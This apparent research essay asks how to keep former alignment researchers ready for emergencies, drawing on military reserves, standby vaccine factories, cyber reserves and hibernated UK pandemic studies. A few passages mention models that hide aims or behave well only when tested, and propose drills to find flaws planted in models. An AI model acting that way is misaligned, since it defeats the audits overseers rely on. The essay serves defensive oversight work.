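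The best-known audit finding is that about a quarter of the Ready Reserve was not readily available after September 2001. These seem to have been mainly people whom the services had trouble finding or were reluctant to use, rather than people who had lost their skills, because the Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) and a very small inactive part of the National Guard made up 26% of the Ready Reserve in 2002.

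GAO also reported in 2003 that over 70,000 members of the Selected Reserve could not deploy because they had not completed their training. Most were new recruits waiting for or still in initial training, rather than trained members who had forgotten their skills. The law forbade sending these recruits overseas until they finished. Between 7% and 10% of the Selected Reserve was in this position every year from 1997 to 2002.

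The records on the IRR were much worse. In April 2003 the Army estimated that it had wrong addresses for at least 40,400 members, although a contractor had been checking its bad addresses against a credit bureau's database for four years. The services also mailed questionnaires, and response rates ranged from 25% in the Coast Guard to 51% in the Navy. When the services ordered small groups to attend a one-day screening, or muster, 56% of the Marines came but only 26% of the soldiers did.

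In February 2003 the Army sent mobilisation orders to 345 IRR members. It excused 164 of them for medical and other reasons and let another 35 report late. At most 146 people, or 42%, could have reported on time, even though all of them had a legal duty to report.

Commanders therefore preferred people who had been drilling, which caused problems for other units. One Army hospital unit was 142 people short of its authorised strength of 509 and had no commanding officer. The Army filled the gaps from four other reserve units, and later had to mobilise the unit whose commander it had taken. The Air Force did not consider calling up any of its 3,900 Individual Ready Reserve members with security training, while more than 9,000 Army National Guard soldiers guarded its bases.

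Attendance has since worsened. *Improving Muster Rates for the Individual Ready Reserve* (Santos, Peterson et al., 2021) reports that 84% of the soldiers ordered to muster in fiscal year 2018 did not comply, nor did 87% in 2019, even though soldiers could by then complete the duty online and those who came in person could receive $242.50. The Army had no valid contact details for 67% of its IRR soldiers.

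Santos and colleagues surveyed 116 of the career counsellors who run musters to find out why. The counsellors said that soldiers typically knew little or nothing about the IRR. Many had met soldiers who refused to attend because they thought they had finished their service or wanted nothing more to do with the Army. Some of the addresses are bad because soldiers often give their current address when they leave, which is the base they are about to move away from.

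But the Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) does supply people in a long war. Between March 2003 and August 2006, the Army and Marine Corps recalled about 18,000 members, and nearly 8,400 went to Iraq, according to Nieberg (2026), in *Pentagon calls Individual Ready Reserve a ‘mobilization asset’ in new policy*. The policy, issued in March 2026, requires the services to plan for using the IRR and to prepare refresher training. A former Pentagon adviser told Nieberg that the last exercise to test the IRR took place in the 1970s.

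### What recalled soldiers could still do

The Gulf War gave psychologists at the US Army Research Institute a rare chance to test reservists during a real call-up. In January 1991 the Army recalled about 20,000 soldiers from the Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) and sent them through training stations before assigning them. Robert Wisher and three colleagues collected 6,390 scores from written and weapons tests at seven stations. *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM* (Evans, 1992) summarises their results.

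Soldiers' job knowledge declined mostly within six months of leaving, while their weapons skills declined mostly after ten months. This fits the laboratory finding that people forget memorised material faster than trained movements. A soldier's performance on an earlier skills test best predicted how much he had retained. Soldiers who had come straight from active duty also retained more than others.

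Evans followed one company of 241 infantrymen through refresher training at Fort Benning. Most did well, with "little apparent decay in their basic skills", and those who had come straight from an active unit did best. But the Army had recalled only soldiers who had joined the Individual Ready Reserve within the previous year, about 12% of the pool. The tests covered tasks such as firing a machine gun and adjusting rifle sights, but recalled infantrymen thought they needed more training in advanced skills.

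Wisher's team also found that soldiers' opinions of their own skill matched their test results fairly well, unlike those of the pilots in Hollister's study. The soldiers usually answered the questionnaire just before they left the training station, soon after finding out how well they could do. A reservist's opinion of her own skill may therefore be more useful after a drill than before one.

Two years later the institute tested people who had been away for much longer. Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994), in *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, studied fewer than 100 engineers who had left active duty from seven months to more than ten years earlier. The engineers took a written test, retrained for five days and took the test again. The researchers also watched them perform 18 practical tasks.

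How long the engineers had been away had no systematic effect on their initial scores or their improvement. Previous experience did matter. After retraining, 75% of those who had served a full tour reached the standard, compared with 53% of those who had received only initial training. Aptitude mattered more, with 93% of engineers who had scored in the top half on the armed forces' entrance test reaching the standard, compared with 47% of the rest.

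These results may be consistent with those from 1991. Everyone in the later study was already past the first six months, so if most of the decline in job knowledge comes in that period, there may have been little further decline to detect. However, the engineers were volunteers, and they did the practical tasks immediately after instruction. Wisher and colleagues warned that a soldier might just be copying the instructor and forget the task minutes later.

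The Army was calling people back in order of how recently they had left. Wisher and colleagues recommended that it also consider aptitude and previous service, and accept people who had been away for up to three years. This suggests that an alignment researcher with five good years in the field could be a better reservist than one who left more recently after a short fellowship. But army engineering changes far more slowly than AI models do, so time away would probably matter more in alignment.

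### Reserves of technical experts

Old rosters contain few people with new skills. Nieberg's source thought the Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) probably had few drone operators or cyber specialists, because those fields are young. Congress has looked for other ways to find technical staff. Kamarck and Theohary, in *FY2023 NDAA*, describe proposals to use reservists and civilians against cyber threats.

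In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps. Its civilian members would work on real government projects as advisers, instructors or developers for at least 38 days a year, about as long as members of the Selected Reserve train. A bill introduced later that year would have created a similar corps with a commitment of 30 days a year.

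The US Army created a much smaller scheme, Detachment 201, in June 2025. It commissioned four senior technologists with backgrounds at companies including Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as part-time lieutenant colonels, each expected to advise the Army on technology for about 120 hours a year. They keep their civilian jobs, which keep their technical knowledge current, but such a small advisory group provides no evidence about whether a larger reserve would report for duty in an emergency.

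Detachment 201 also takes the opposite approach from the 1964 order to conflicts of interest. Under the order, executive reservists could train but not advise, whereas the detachment's four officers are there to advise, and some of their companies sell to the armed forces. An alignment reserve would face the same choice, since many of its members would work for the companies whose models they might have to examine.

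No standing reserve of alignment researchers appears to exist in late 2026. Greenblatt's help with the Hugging Face investigation came close to a call-up and shows how quickly an active expert can respond. But he was already working in the field, so it doesn't show whether someone who had left could do the same.

### Former alignment researchers as reservists

A roster can preserve contact details if somebody keeps checking them, but members keep their skills only by using them in a day job or a drill. The IRR's experience suggests that even contact details are hard to keep current. A small alignment roster would be easier to manage, because its coordinator could know everyone on it and phone them twice a year. The coordinator should also expect some members to refuse. If only 42% of people could come on time, as in the Army's 2003 call-up, a funder who wanted 30 researchers would need about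 71 names. Volunteers might be more willing than former soldiers facing a war, but they would have no legal duty to come.

Reservists' employers might also object to a call-up. New evidence that models were misaligned would give AI companies an urgent reason to keep their own experienced staff, much as hospitals needed their nurses in the pandemic. The companies might already have put reservists to work by the time an independent reserve called them up. Funders could ask employers to sign release agreements in advance. They could also recruit some reservists from universities and from companies that do not build frontier models, which would reduce conflicts of interest too.

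The main argument for a cheap roster is that alignment research and general machine learning require many of the same skills. A former alignment researcher who now trains models for a living still writes research code, runs evaluations and debugs experiments on current systems. She may do this more often than any drill would require, and get quicker feedback. If most of the skills are shared, the corps only needs to keep her contact details and give her a short refresher.

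This argument is strongest for engineering, which matters less now that, as Leike describes, Claude does most of it. Judgement matters more, and ordinary machine-learning work develops some of that too. Any good machine-learning researcher learns to suspect an unexpectedly high score, because test data may have leaked into training or the scoring code may have a bug. But she may seldom encounter a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, or build a model organism to see whether an audit would catch it. Drills should concentrate on these tasks, since the day job already covers much of the rest.

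While the field is still active, funders could measure how much of the skill alignment researchers share with other machine-learning engineers. They could give the same model with a planted flaw to current alignment researchers, people who left the field two years ago and machine-learning engineers with no experience in it, then compare how often and how quickly each group finds the flaw. If the engineers did nearly as well after a week of instruction, a reserve would add little, because funders could recruit from the whole industry. If the former researchers did much better than the engineers but clearly worse than current researchers, funders would have good reason to keep a roster and run regular drills.

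## Contracts and drills for capacity paid to stand by

The reserves in the previous section relied on volunteers or on a legal obligation to report for duty. A funder of alignment research cannot compel anyone to serve, but it can pay people to stay ready, as governments pay some companies to do. The contracts specify what the governments get for their money, and records from two of the schemes show what happened when the government called on them.

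### The terms of a retainer

Under a simple retainer, a supplier promises to drop other work when the payer calls. The fee covers the cost of that promise but gives the supplier no reason to practise. Preparation reduces the supplier's profit, and if no emergency arrives, nobody finds out that it skipped the preparation.

Payers can correct this by adding other terms, such as a guarantee of ordinary business in quiet times, which keeps the supplier's staff doing the relevant work. In the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, American airlines promise aircraft to the armed forces for emergencies and get preference for the government's routine transport contracts in return. Their crews already fly regularly as part of their jobs, so the government does not have to pay for practice.

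A payer can also require exercises and convert any unused hours it has bought into other work, such as training or inspections. If the supplier fails to activate, the payer can withhold fees or claim damages. These penalties are the weakest of the terms because they take effect after the failure, when the payer may have no other supplier.

### Vaccine factories in the United States

In 2012 the US government set up centres that were meant to switch quickly to making whatever vaccine or drug an emergency required. ASPR's *Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing* (2012), a fact sheet from the federal office for health emergencies, traces them to a 2010 review that called for flexible capacity against "any threat, known or unknown". Emergent BioSolutions established one of the centres in Baltimore, where its Bayview plant later made COVID-19 vaccines.

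Most public information about the plant's performance comes from *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The Democratic majority's staff wrote it for two committee chairs, but it draws heavily on the company's own emails. In May 2020 the government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. Emergent had to keep the reserved capacity "in a state of readiness" to manufacture under current good manufacturing practices, the legal minimum standards for making medicines.

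The government already had evidence that the plant was not ready. In April 2020 BARDA, the federal agency that funds emergency vaccines and drugs, found "failure of quality systems" there. The same month, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that employees had not been trained in the particular operations they performed. In June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial operations. BARDA's audit that summer found three critical problems. In July the government added $30 million to the contract to reserve more capacity.

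The payment terms did little to encourage practice. Under BARDA's (2020) task order, Emergent received a fee for reserving capacity, which it could earn without making anything. When it made a batch for the government, it credited the fee towards that batch, and the government paid any remaining cost.

Production started in late July 2020, before Emergent had fixed all the deficiencies. That summer, the company told the government that most of its temporary employees had little or no pharmaceutical experience. Between July 2020 and April 2021, Emergent or AstraZeneca stopped or rejected a third of the commercial AstraZeneca batches. AstraZeneca's specialists blamed poor cleaning for part of the problem. In March 2021, tests showed that material from the AstraZeneca vaccine had contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and the government halted production the next month.

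By the subcommittee's count, the FDA released about 180 million doses that the plant made before the halt, while 240 million were destroyed because of quality failures and another 60 million expired in quarantine. Emergent then resumed work and made 15 more batches for Johnson & Johnson, equal to about 225 million doses, but six of those batches had failed by May 2022. In August, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) reported that the rest would be destroyed too, bringing the total wasted to 525 million doses. On these figures, only about a quarter of the doses the plant made were usable. Emergent had disputed the earlier total of 400 million, according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*.

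Lack of use explains part of this failure. Emergent's internal notes from September 2020 record that the plant lacked maturity in commercial manufacturing, and Johnson & Johnson's compliance director worried about its "limited experience". An AstraZeneca representative thought the building itself was suitable. The government had reserved rooms and equipment, but Emergent then had to hire many of the people to run them. Many of those people had never had the skills, rather than having lost them during a quiet period.

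But idleness cannot explain the last 15 batches, which Emergent made after more than eight months of production and a pause of over three months for repairs. Management was also at fault. Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote that he had warned senior executives about quality "for a few years", and the people in charge of quality kept changing. Practice seems to have helped little without training and supervision.

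Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines, told committee staff that the agency had also wrongly assumed an experienced manufacturer could make these vaccines well. A funder could make a similar mistake by assuming that any good machine-learning engineer can audit a model for hidden aims.

The penalties were limited. The government stopped paying after the contamination and ended the contract in November 2021, by which time Emergent had received $330 million. BARDA's director said the government could have terminated for default, but it chose a termination "for convenience" to avoid a long legal battle. It did not ask for the earlier payments back, because the FDA had cleared some of the vaccine. Emergent BioSolutions' *Emergent and HHS Agree to End CIADM Arrangement* describes the termination as a mutual agreement that the company had proposed.

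### Reserved vaccine production in Europe

The European Union has since bought standby vaccine capacity on different terms. Its EU FAB scheme reserves production lines in factories that already make vaccines. Holmquist (2022), in *Manufacturing capacities for pandemic preparedness*, set out the plan for HERA, the European Commission's health emergency authority. Companies keep their factories, use them for regular business, and receive a "preparedness fee" for staying ready to switch. In a crisis the Commission has first claim on the capacity. The planned price was €160 million a year for up to eight years.

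HaDEA, the agency that manages the contracts, signed them with four contractors in June 2023, according to its *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023). One is Pfizer, with plants in Ireland and Belgium, and the others are Dutch and Spanish producers. Together they must be able to supply 325 million doses a year, so at the planned price the Commission pays about 50 cents a year for each dose it could order, and pays extra for the vaccines.

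The contractors must keep their facilities up to date and their staff trained, monitor their supply chains and stockpile where necessary. They use three vaccine technologies, which gives the Commission some protection if one does not suit the next disease. One contractor, Bilthoven Biologicals, has opened new pandemic facilities that took 12 months to complete, according to HERA.

The Commission does not appear to have activated EU FAB in an emergency, so nobody knows how fast the factories would switch to emergency production. After the EU recognises an emergency, officials must select vaccines, conclude supply contracts and decide to activate the factories before they can send the call to manufacture. Some of these steps have to wait for the emergency, since nobody can choose a vaccine for an unknown disease.

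HERA also runs a cheaper scheme called RAMP UP, a voluntary network of manufacturers that HERA describes as free to join. The network collects information about who could make what and prepares procedures in advance. It could be valuable as a well-kept roster, but it does not pay anybody to practise.

### Expert days in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is the scheme closest to a retainer for researchers, because it buys experts' time. If hackers disable a hospital's or ministry's network, the government can ask the reserve for help, and private security companies send people to contain the attack and restore the systems. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, buys the services in advance and assesses most requests. It received €36 million for three years under an agreement signed in August 2025, according to ENISA's *How will the EU Cybersecurity Reserve be funded?*.

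The most useful contract term covers what happens to expert time left unused in years with few incidents. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) says that unused expert days can be converted into preparedness services, which help clients prevent and prepare for incidents. The payer then gets something for its money even if no attack comes, and the experts spend the paid time on related work, possibly inside systems they might later have to rescue.

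Conversion alone is unlikely to keep these experts in practice, because preventing an attack is different work from containing one. Most of them presumably stay in practice by responding to other clients' incidents all year, as airline crews do by flying passengers. The main benefit of conversion may be that it makes the budget easier to defend.

ENISA's providers must also pass a check on who owns or controls them, so that a hostile government cannot enter a ministry's network through a contractor. An alignment reserve would need a similar check for ties to AI companies.

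The reserve is still new, and ENISA does not appear to have published any record of how quickly the reserve's experts arrive or how well they perform. The Council of the European Union has since approved Ukraine's inclusion, according to Digital Watch's *EU extends Cybersecurity Reserve support to Ukraine*. Ukraine may bring the reserve more work than most members would.

### The cargo ships that had to sail without warning

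The US Ready Reserve Force has a much better record of testing. It consists of cargo ships that wait in port to carry military equipment overseas. The US Maritime Administration (MARAD) owns the ships, and private companies maintain and crew them. MARAD's *President Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Commits $6.2 Billion* announces 20 contracts for 51 ships. The contracts run for ten years, according to Ocean News' *US Transportation Secretary Signs Contracts to Manage America's Ready Reserve Force*, so the $6.2 billion comes to about $12 million per ship per year. The contracts cover repairs, crewing, activation and operation, and the ships must be able to sail within five days.

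In a September 2019 test, the US Transportation Command activated 33 ships with little notice, some from the Ready Reserve Force and some from a similar fleet run by the Navy's Military Sealift Command. *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (The Maritime Executive, 2019) reports that 27 ships, or 82%, were ready for sea within five days, just above the target of 80%. Six of the 27 had faults that would have delayed a mission, so 21 of the 33 ships, or 64%, could have left on one without delay.

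Even 64% overstates how much of the whole fleet was usable. Planners could not choose 23 of the 61 ships because 12 had already broken down, 10 were in planned maintenance and one was too tall to leave its port. Five more were available but took no part. If all five had worked perfectly, the military would have had 26 usable ships, or 43% of the fleet. A drill of a research reserve should also count the people who were too busy, ill or out of contact to take part.

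The drill revealed faults that would have been hard to find in port. None of the four large vehicle carriers reached their target speed of 24 knots. Three ships could not communicate securely, and three had broken equipment for making fresh water that their crews could not repair at sea.

Most of the reported faults were in machinery, so the drill is weaker evidence about people's skills. Mark Buzby, then the Maritime Administrator, told Defense News that there were enough mariners to crew the ships at first but that a long operation would be difficult. Many of the crew already work on other ships, so they face the same problem as the nurses in the medical reserves.

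RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* criticises the practice activations for poorly reflecting what a real one would involve. It also argues that ships should not have to be ready sooner than the rest of the system that delivers the cargo. Paying for a ship that can sail in five days is of little use if the tanks take two weeks to reach the port.

Unannounced drills are still better than asking operators how ready they are. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Military Sealift Command had not accurately reported the readiness of 15 of its ships. In February 2021, employees at Emergent's plant deliberately hid a problem from FDA inspectors. They removed warning tags from two containers of suspect vaccine material about an hour before the inspectors toured the building, and put the tags back that evening.

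### Which terms kept people working

| Scheme | Price | Staff's work between emergencies | Record when called on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent's Baltimore plant | $330 million paid of a $628 million contract | Little commercial production before 2020 | About 180 million doses released and 525 million wasted |
| EU FAB | About €160 million a year, as planned | The companies' ordinary vaccine production | None known |
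| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | €36 million over three years | Other clients, and converted expert days | None published |
| Ready Reserve Force | $6.2 billion over ten years | Maintenance and practice activations | 21 of 33 ships fit for a mission in 2019, including some Navy ships |

Of the four, only Emergent's plant failed badly in a real emergency, and lack of use seems to have mattered most there. The two European schemes keep people working by buying capacity from businesses that are already busy. That looks like the better design, but neither scheme has a track record yet, and a busy company may be reluctant to drop its other customers in a crisis.

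The Ready Reserve Force has no ordinary business to keep its ships ready, because nobody charters a 40-year-old steamship for regular trade. The government therefore pays for maintenance and for drills that move the ships. This costs far more than an availability fee, and in 2019 a third of the activated ships were still unfit for an immediate mission.

If alignment researchers audit or train models in their regular jobs, a retainer needs to cover practice only in the skills they no longer use. If demand for such work has disappeared, the funder has to arrange practice for them.

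### A retainer for alignment researchers

As of late 2026, no funder appears to pay former alignment researchers to stay on call, though a small private arrangement would be easy to miss. Most grants pay for current work, so the researcher has no obligation to the funder after the grant ends. The terms of the four schemes suggest how a funder could write a better contract.

It should pay mainly for hours of practice, with only a small fee for availability. Suppose each member gives 136 hours a year, or 17 eight-hour days, from a working year of 1,800 hours:

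| Activity | Hours per person per year |
|---|---|
| Three two-day sessions on current models and tools | 48 |
| A yearly exercise to find planted flaws in a current model | 32 |
| Scoring and discussion of the exercise | 8 |
| Checks of contact details, access and the employer's consent | 8 |
| Prepaid call-up time, converted into real audits if unused | 40 |
| Total | 136 |

The sessions and the exercise bring members back every three months, within the interval that the retention experiments suggest. In a quiet year each member would get 120 hours of hands-on work, including the 40 converted hours. That is well under half of the 38 days that American military reservists train, but a larger share of it would be spent on the work itself. The converted hours would be useful to whoever needs an audit, although they provide weaker feedback than the exercise.

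The organisers should announce the yearly exercise only a few days ahead. They could train a flaw into a recent open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Members would have to find the flaw with the tools in use at the time, which would probably include AI agents. The organisers should record each member's first answer and how long it took, and people who designed the flaw should not score their friends.

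Researchers who are called up may well have to study a closed commercial model. They would then need access to its internals, perhaps some of its training data, and enough computing power to run experiments. These resources matter as much as the researchers, for the reason RAND gives about ships and cargo. The funder should sign access agreements with developers while relations are calm, and reserve computing time with a cloud provider. Someone should log in every quarter to check that the access still works, because such agreements go out of date, as the approvals for hibernated studies do.

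The contract needs to make it easy to call up reservists. Requiring proof of misalignment first would delay the call-up too long, since finding that proof is a large part of the reservists' job. The funder could appoint three people from outside the AI companies and let any two of them call up part of the roster for a week. They might do so when independent researchers find that a widely used model behaves well only when tested, or when a developer or government asks for help after an incident. Because the funder has already paid for 40 hours of each member's time, a one-week false alarm would add almost nothing to the pay bill. A longer call-up would require full salaries and the employer's agreement, and the contract should settle both beforehand.

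Penalties should be mild. A funder who sued a volunteer for refusing to come would have trouble recruiting anyone else. Paying only for sessions that people attend and dropping members who miss two in a row would be enough, and would also keep the roster accurate.

The cost is modest. At the salaries in the Anthropic advert, $350,000 to $500,000 a year, 136 hours of one person's time would cost about $26,000 to $38,000. The previous section estimated that a funder might need 71 people on its list to be sure of 30. Paying all 71 would cost $1.9 million to $2.7 million a year, and three full-time staff to design the exercises would add $1 million to $1.5 million at the same salaries. The total, excluding computing costs, is less than half of one percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety and related work in 2026.

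### Idle pay, refusals and impatient funders

Most of the retainer money in this design pays for work rather than for standing by, but a critic could argue that full-time staff would do that work better. The 71 members would together work 9,656 hours a year, about as much as five full-time researchers. Those five would be far better practised than any reservist, and they could teach others.

I think this is the hardest choice a funder would face, and the right answer depends on how much warning there will be. Five experts with money to hire could rebuild a good deal of the field in a year, but if the warning is only a week, five people are too few and there is no time to train more. The three full-time organisers in the example provide a little of both options, and a funder with less money should probably pay for them before the roster.

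The best researchers may also decline. Someone who earns $500,000 a year doesn't need another $38,000, and her employer may forbid outside work on competitors' models. Those who accept might be the people with the fewest other demands on their time. Some good researchers would join because they care about the problem, if their employers allowed it. The funder can also use the exercise as an entrance test, so that it can at least tell from the scores if the roster is weak.

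One way around the veto is to contract with organisations, as all four governments' schemes do. A non-profit or security company that audits models for paying clients could promise a team of eight, keep it together between emergencies and give its members regular work. The ambulance study's finding about turnover supports this, since an organisation can replace someone who leaves and train the successor. The company might send whoever is free when called, as Emergent filled its plant with temporary staff, so the contract should name the key people and require them to take part in the exercise.

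Funders may lose interest before the researchers do. The reserve would be hardest to justify after years in which nothing had gone wrong, which is also when it would be needed most. The National Defense Executive Reserve declined in much this way, with minimal funding and hardly any training. A funder could protect the retainer by paying for ten years in advance, which would cost about $29 million to $42 million at today's salaries, excluding computing. It could place the money with a separate trustee, who would release it each year only if an outside team had run the exercise and published the scores. The trustee could also end the contract if the scores stayed poor, whereas the American government kept paying Emergent through several failed inspections.

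## Research studies put on hold and activated in the COVID-19 pandemic

A hibernated study, unlike a retainer, needs most of its money at the start and a smaller sum each year after that. British researchers prepared eight such studies for an influenza pandemic and kept them on hold for years. In 2020 they had to use them against COVID-19 instead. This is the closest known test of dormant research capacity, although most of the evidence comes from the people who ran the studies.

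### Why Britain prepared studies in advance

The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a large public funder of British health research, quickly funded studies of the 2009 H1N1 influenza (swine flu) pandemic. Some of them finished too late to have much effect on patients' care (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019, *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio*). NIHR had to call for proposals, assess them and award the money, and the researchers then needed ethical and regulatory approval. One team that already had funding from 2008 published results within weeks of the first two British cases.

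Such delays harm clinical trials most, because trials run out of patients when the wave ends. *Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation* (Lim, Meakin and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2009 trial of corticosteroids (anti-inflammatory drugs) in critically ill patients. The trial began two to three weeks after the pandemic peaked and recruited 26 of the 438 people it needed.

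According to Whitham, Brittain and colleagues (2013), in *Randomised trials during a public health crisis, such as pandemic flu*, NIHR issued a call for pandemic influenza research in 2011 and funded eight studies in 2012. Each team obtained its permissions, arranged its data collection and ran a pilot where possible, then put the study on standby.

The programme was cheap. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* counts nine hibernated contracts and puts their total cost at about £3.8 million between 2009 and January 2020. That is roughly £42,000 per contract per year, too little to employ a full-time team on any of them.

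### The studies and their upkeep

The table combines information from the 2019 paper and *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), an account from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Study | Task in a pandemic | What kept it ready | Status in spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FluTEST | Survey the public's knowledge and behaviour by telephone | Tested questions, published for anyone to use | Running |
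| EAVE | Link medical records to measure how well vaccines and drugs work | Automated analysis | Awaiting permissions |
| FLU-CATs | Check tools that help family doctors decide whom to send to hospital | A small run every winter | Running |
| PAINTED | Find the best way to sort patients in emergency departments | A pilot study | Running as PRIEST, after a new review |
| UKOSS influenza study | Follow pregnant women in hospital with influenza | A reporting system in regular use | Running |
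| ASAP | Test a steroid against a placebo in hospital patients | Annual checks and a drill | Part of a larger trial, RECOVERY |
| RTM | Forecast the epidemic | Trained public health staff and use on seasonal influenza | Running |
| PIPS | Measure how many people had caught the virus, from blood samples | A yearly national health survey | Not activated |

The teams expected staff shortages in a pandemic, because people would fall ill or move to the wards. Lim and colleagues cite an estimate that up to half of staff might be absent at some point. The EAVE and PIPS teams automated their analysis so that substitutes could run it. The FLU-CATs team archived its analysis methods and tested them against the record systems then in use. The ASAP team asked every hospital to name deputies for its key staff, and appointed deputies for the trial's leader.

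ASAP probably needed the most upkeep, since it depended on a drug supply and on hospitals that had agreed to take part. Brittain, Meakin and colleagues (2015) report in *Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic* that they had approvals for 40 hospitals. Every year they checked that each hospital was still ready and interested, reviewed contracts and training materials, and replaced drugs that were about to expire. They called the long wait "extremely challenging".

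### What deteriorated on standby

Hospital administrators regularly tried to close the studies. Their systems had no category for an approved study that was recruiting nobody, so the researchers had to explain the arrangement repeatedly. Simpson and colleagues came to think that "hibernated" was the wrong word, and that labelling the studies as in progress might stop administrators from trying to close them.

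Some studies became outdated because the health service around them changed. The FLU-CATs team had built its study on one brand of electronic record and had to add a second as family doctors gradually abandoned the first. The PAINTED team had designed paper forms for emergency departments that were moving to computers. FluTEST relied on telephone surveys while more households were giving up their landlines. The UKOSS team switched its reporting system from paper to electronic and needed new programming to keep the influenza study usable. It could do this work because it had received extra money to study seasonal influenza.

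The clearest shortage of practised skill was in serology, the testing of blood for antibodies that show past infection. Only a few laboratories could do it for influenza, and a pandemic would have overwhelmed them. The PIPS team's pilot showed that setting up the tests from scratch caused unacceptable delays, even though the study had a full protocol. NIHR responded by paying for laboratory staff to practise the tests during short placements at the World Health Organization's influenza centre. The placements also built a useful connection, because the centre would be among the first to receive a new virus. PIPS never ran, so there is no evidence from 2020 about how well the placements worked.

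### Winter runs and a rehearsal

Three of the study teams did real work between pandemics. FLU-CATs ran each winter in 5 to 20 family practices. Its staff collected data on real patients from current record systems, then used hospital and death records to identify those who had become seriously ill. This work meets all four parts of the test for keeping skill in practice, and also produced useful research on ordinary influenza. The RTM modellers used their system in the 2017–18 influenza season, when they could compare its forecasts with what happened. The UKOSS team collected data on seasonal influenza and studied women exposed to the Zika virus.

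The ASAP team held a drill instead. In September 2015 it activated the trial at one hospital, in Derby, without warning the wider health service of any emergency. Staff completed their online training, and the supplier sent bottles of sterile water in place of the drug. A junior doctor who knew nothing about the trial played the patient, while the hospital's lead investigator played the patient's relative and secretly timed the staff. They dispensed the treatment 23 minutes after hearing that the patient had arrived.

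The drill revealed faults nobody had noticed in the written plans. The one person qualified to release the drug was away, and nobody had arranged cover. Some contact details were wrong and some documents were out of date. The most serious fault concerned the treatment packs. The team had put them into cartons in random order so that a busy doctor could take the next one, but the stock system required pharmacists to unpack the cartons and log each pack, which could have disturbed the order and ruined the randomisation.

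Lim and colleagues concluded that the trial could start within four weeks, as planned. In fact, the treatment reached the hospital on day 28 and the patient enrolled on day 30, a date the organisers had set in advance. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a test with one volunteer at one hospital is little guide to how 40 hospitals would cope in a crisis. But the exercise cost only £1,995, about half of it for one-off preparation. At the same rates, a drill at all 40 hospitals would have cost about £40,000, or 1% of what the Inquiry says the government committed to hibernated studies over a decade.

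In 2018 NIHR tested the whole portfolio and asked the teams to adapt their studies to new infections other than influenza. This was well timed, since the next pandemic was COVID-19.

### Activation in 2020

In their 2020 letter, Simpson and colleagues reported repurposing and activating "eight of nine projects" for COVID-19. FluTEST started first and needed no substantial changes. It also needed the least maintenance between pandemics, because its questions were already in print and telephone polling is a regular business. The UKOSS team only had to replace influenza with COVID-19. The RTM modellers simulated possible scenarios in February, then used early data on cases and deaths to forecast how many intensive-care beds hospitals would need.

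PIPS depended on the Health Survey for England, a host with the advantage of doing similar work every year. PIPS failed when the survey, whose staff visit people at home, cancelled its fieldwork because of social distancing. The designers of PIPS had foreseen this risk. An alignment study that relied on one developer's model could fail in the same way if the developer suspended outside access after an incident.

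The Office for National Statistics then built a large infection survey from scratch, which did much of what the hibernated project had been meant to do. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, told the Inquiry that the survey "came to be admired around the world". He still thought it very important to set up such surveys early in future.

The letter gives nine studies, but Whitham and colleagues in 2013 and the 2019 paper that the letter cites as its source both give eight. The ninth is a study of hospital patients by ISARIC, an international research network. It does not appear in the 2019 paper and was not in the original portfolio, and a different public funder, the Medical Research Council (MRC), paid for it. Its researchers did have an approved protocol before the pandemic, and the study was a success, with more than 3,250 patients by 31 March 2020.

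Five of the original eight studies were running in recognisable form when the letter appeared. ASAP had become part of another trial and PIPS had not started. EAVE, counted as activated in the letter, was still waiting for ethical and privacy permissions because its team wanted to add new kinds of data. It later became one of the most productive of the eight. In early 2021 its successor, EAVE II, used records from almost everyone in Scotland to measure how well a first vaccine dose kept people out of hospital.

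Pre-arranged approvals worked best for studies with broad permissions. The UKOSS and ISARIC teams could start almost at once, while PAINTED and EAVE needed amendments. Alignment researchers who negotiate access in advance should therefore ask for permission to do a type of work, such as reading model internals, on whatever models exist when the emergency comes.

### The steroid trial and RECOVERY

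The ASAP team had planned to give 2,200 patients at about 40 hospitals either 6 mg of the steroid dexamethasone or a placebo once a day for five days. In March 2020 researchers at Oxford launched RECOVERY, a much larger trial that tested several COVID-19 treatments at once. Simpson and colleagues describe its dexamethasone arm as "effectively an adaptation" of ASAP. RECOVERY used the same daily dose for up to ten days, but compared it with usual care instead of a placebo. Wei Shen Lim, who led ASAP, became a RECOVERY investigator and an author of its dexamethasone results.

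The letter is inconsistent about how far this had got. According to its main text, the first patient joined the trial within two weeks of the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March, but according to its table, hospitals were still waiting for the drugs, including dexamethasone. RECOVERY grew quickly once it began, recruiting 6,000 patients in 170 hospitals in just under six weeks, according to *COVID-19 response interim report*, an MRC evaluation by Gale, Viney and colleagues (2021).

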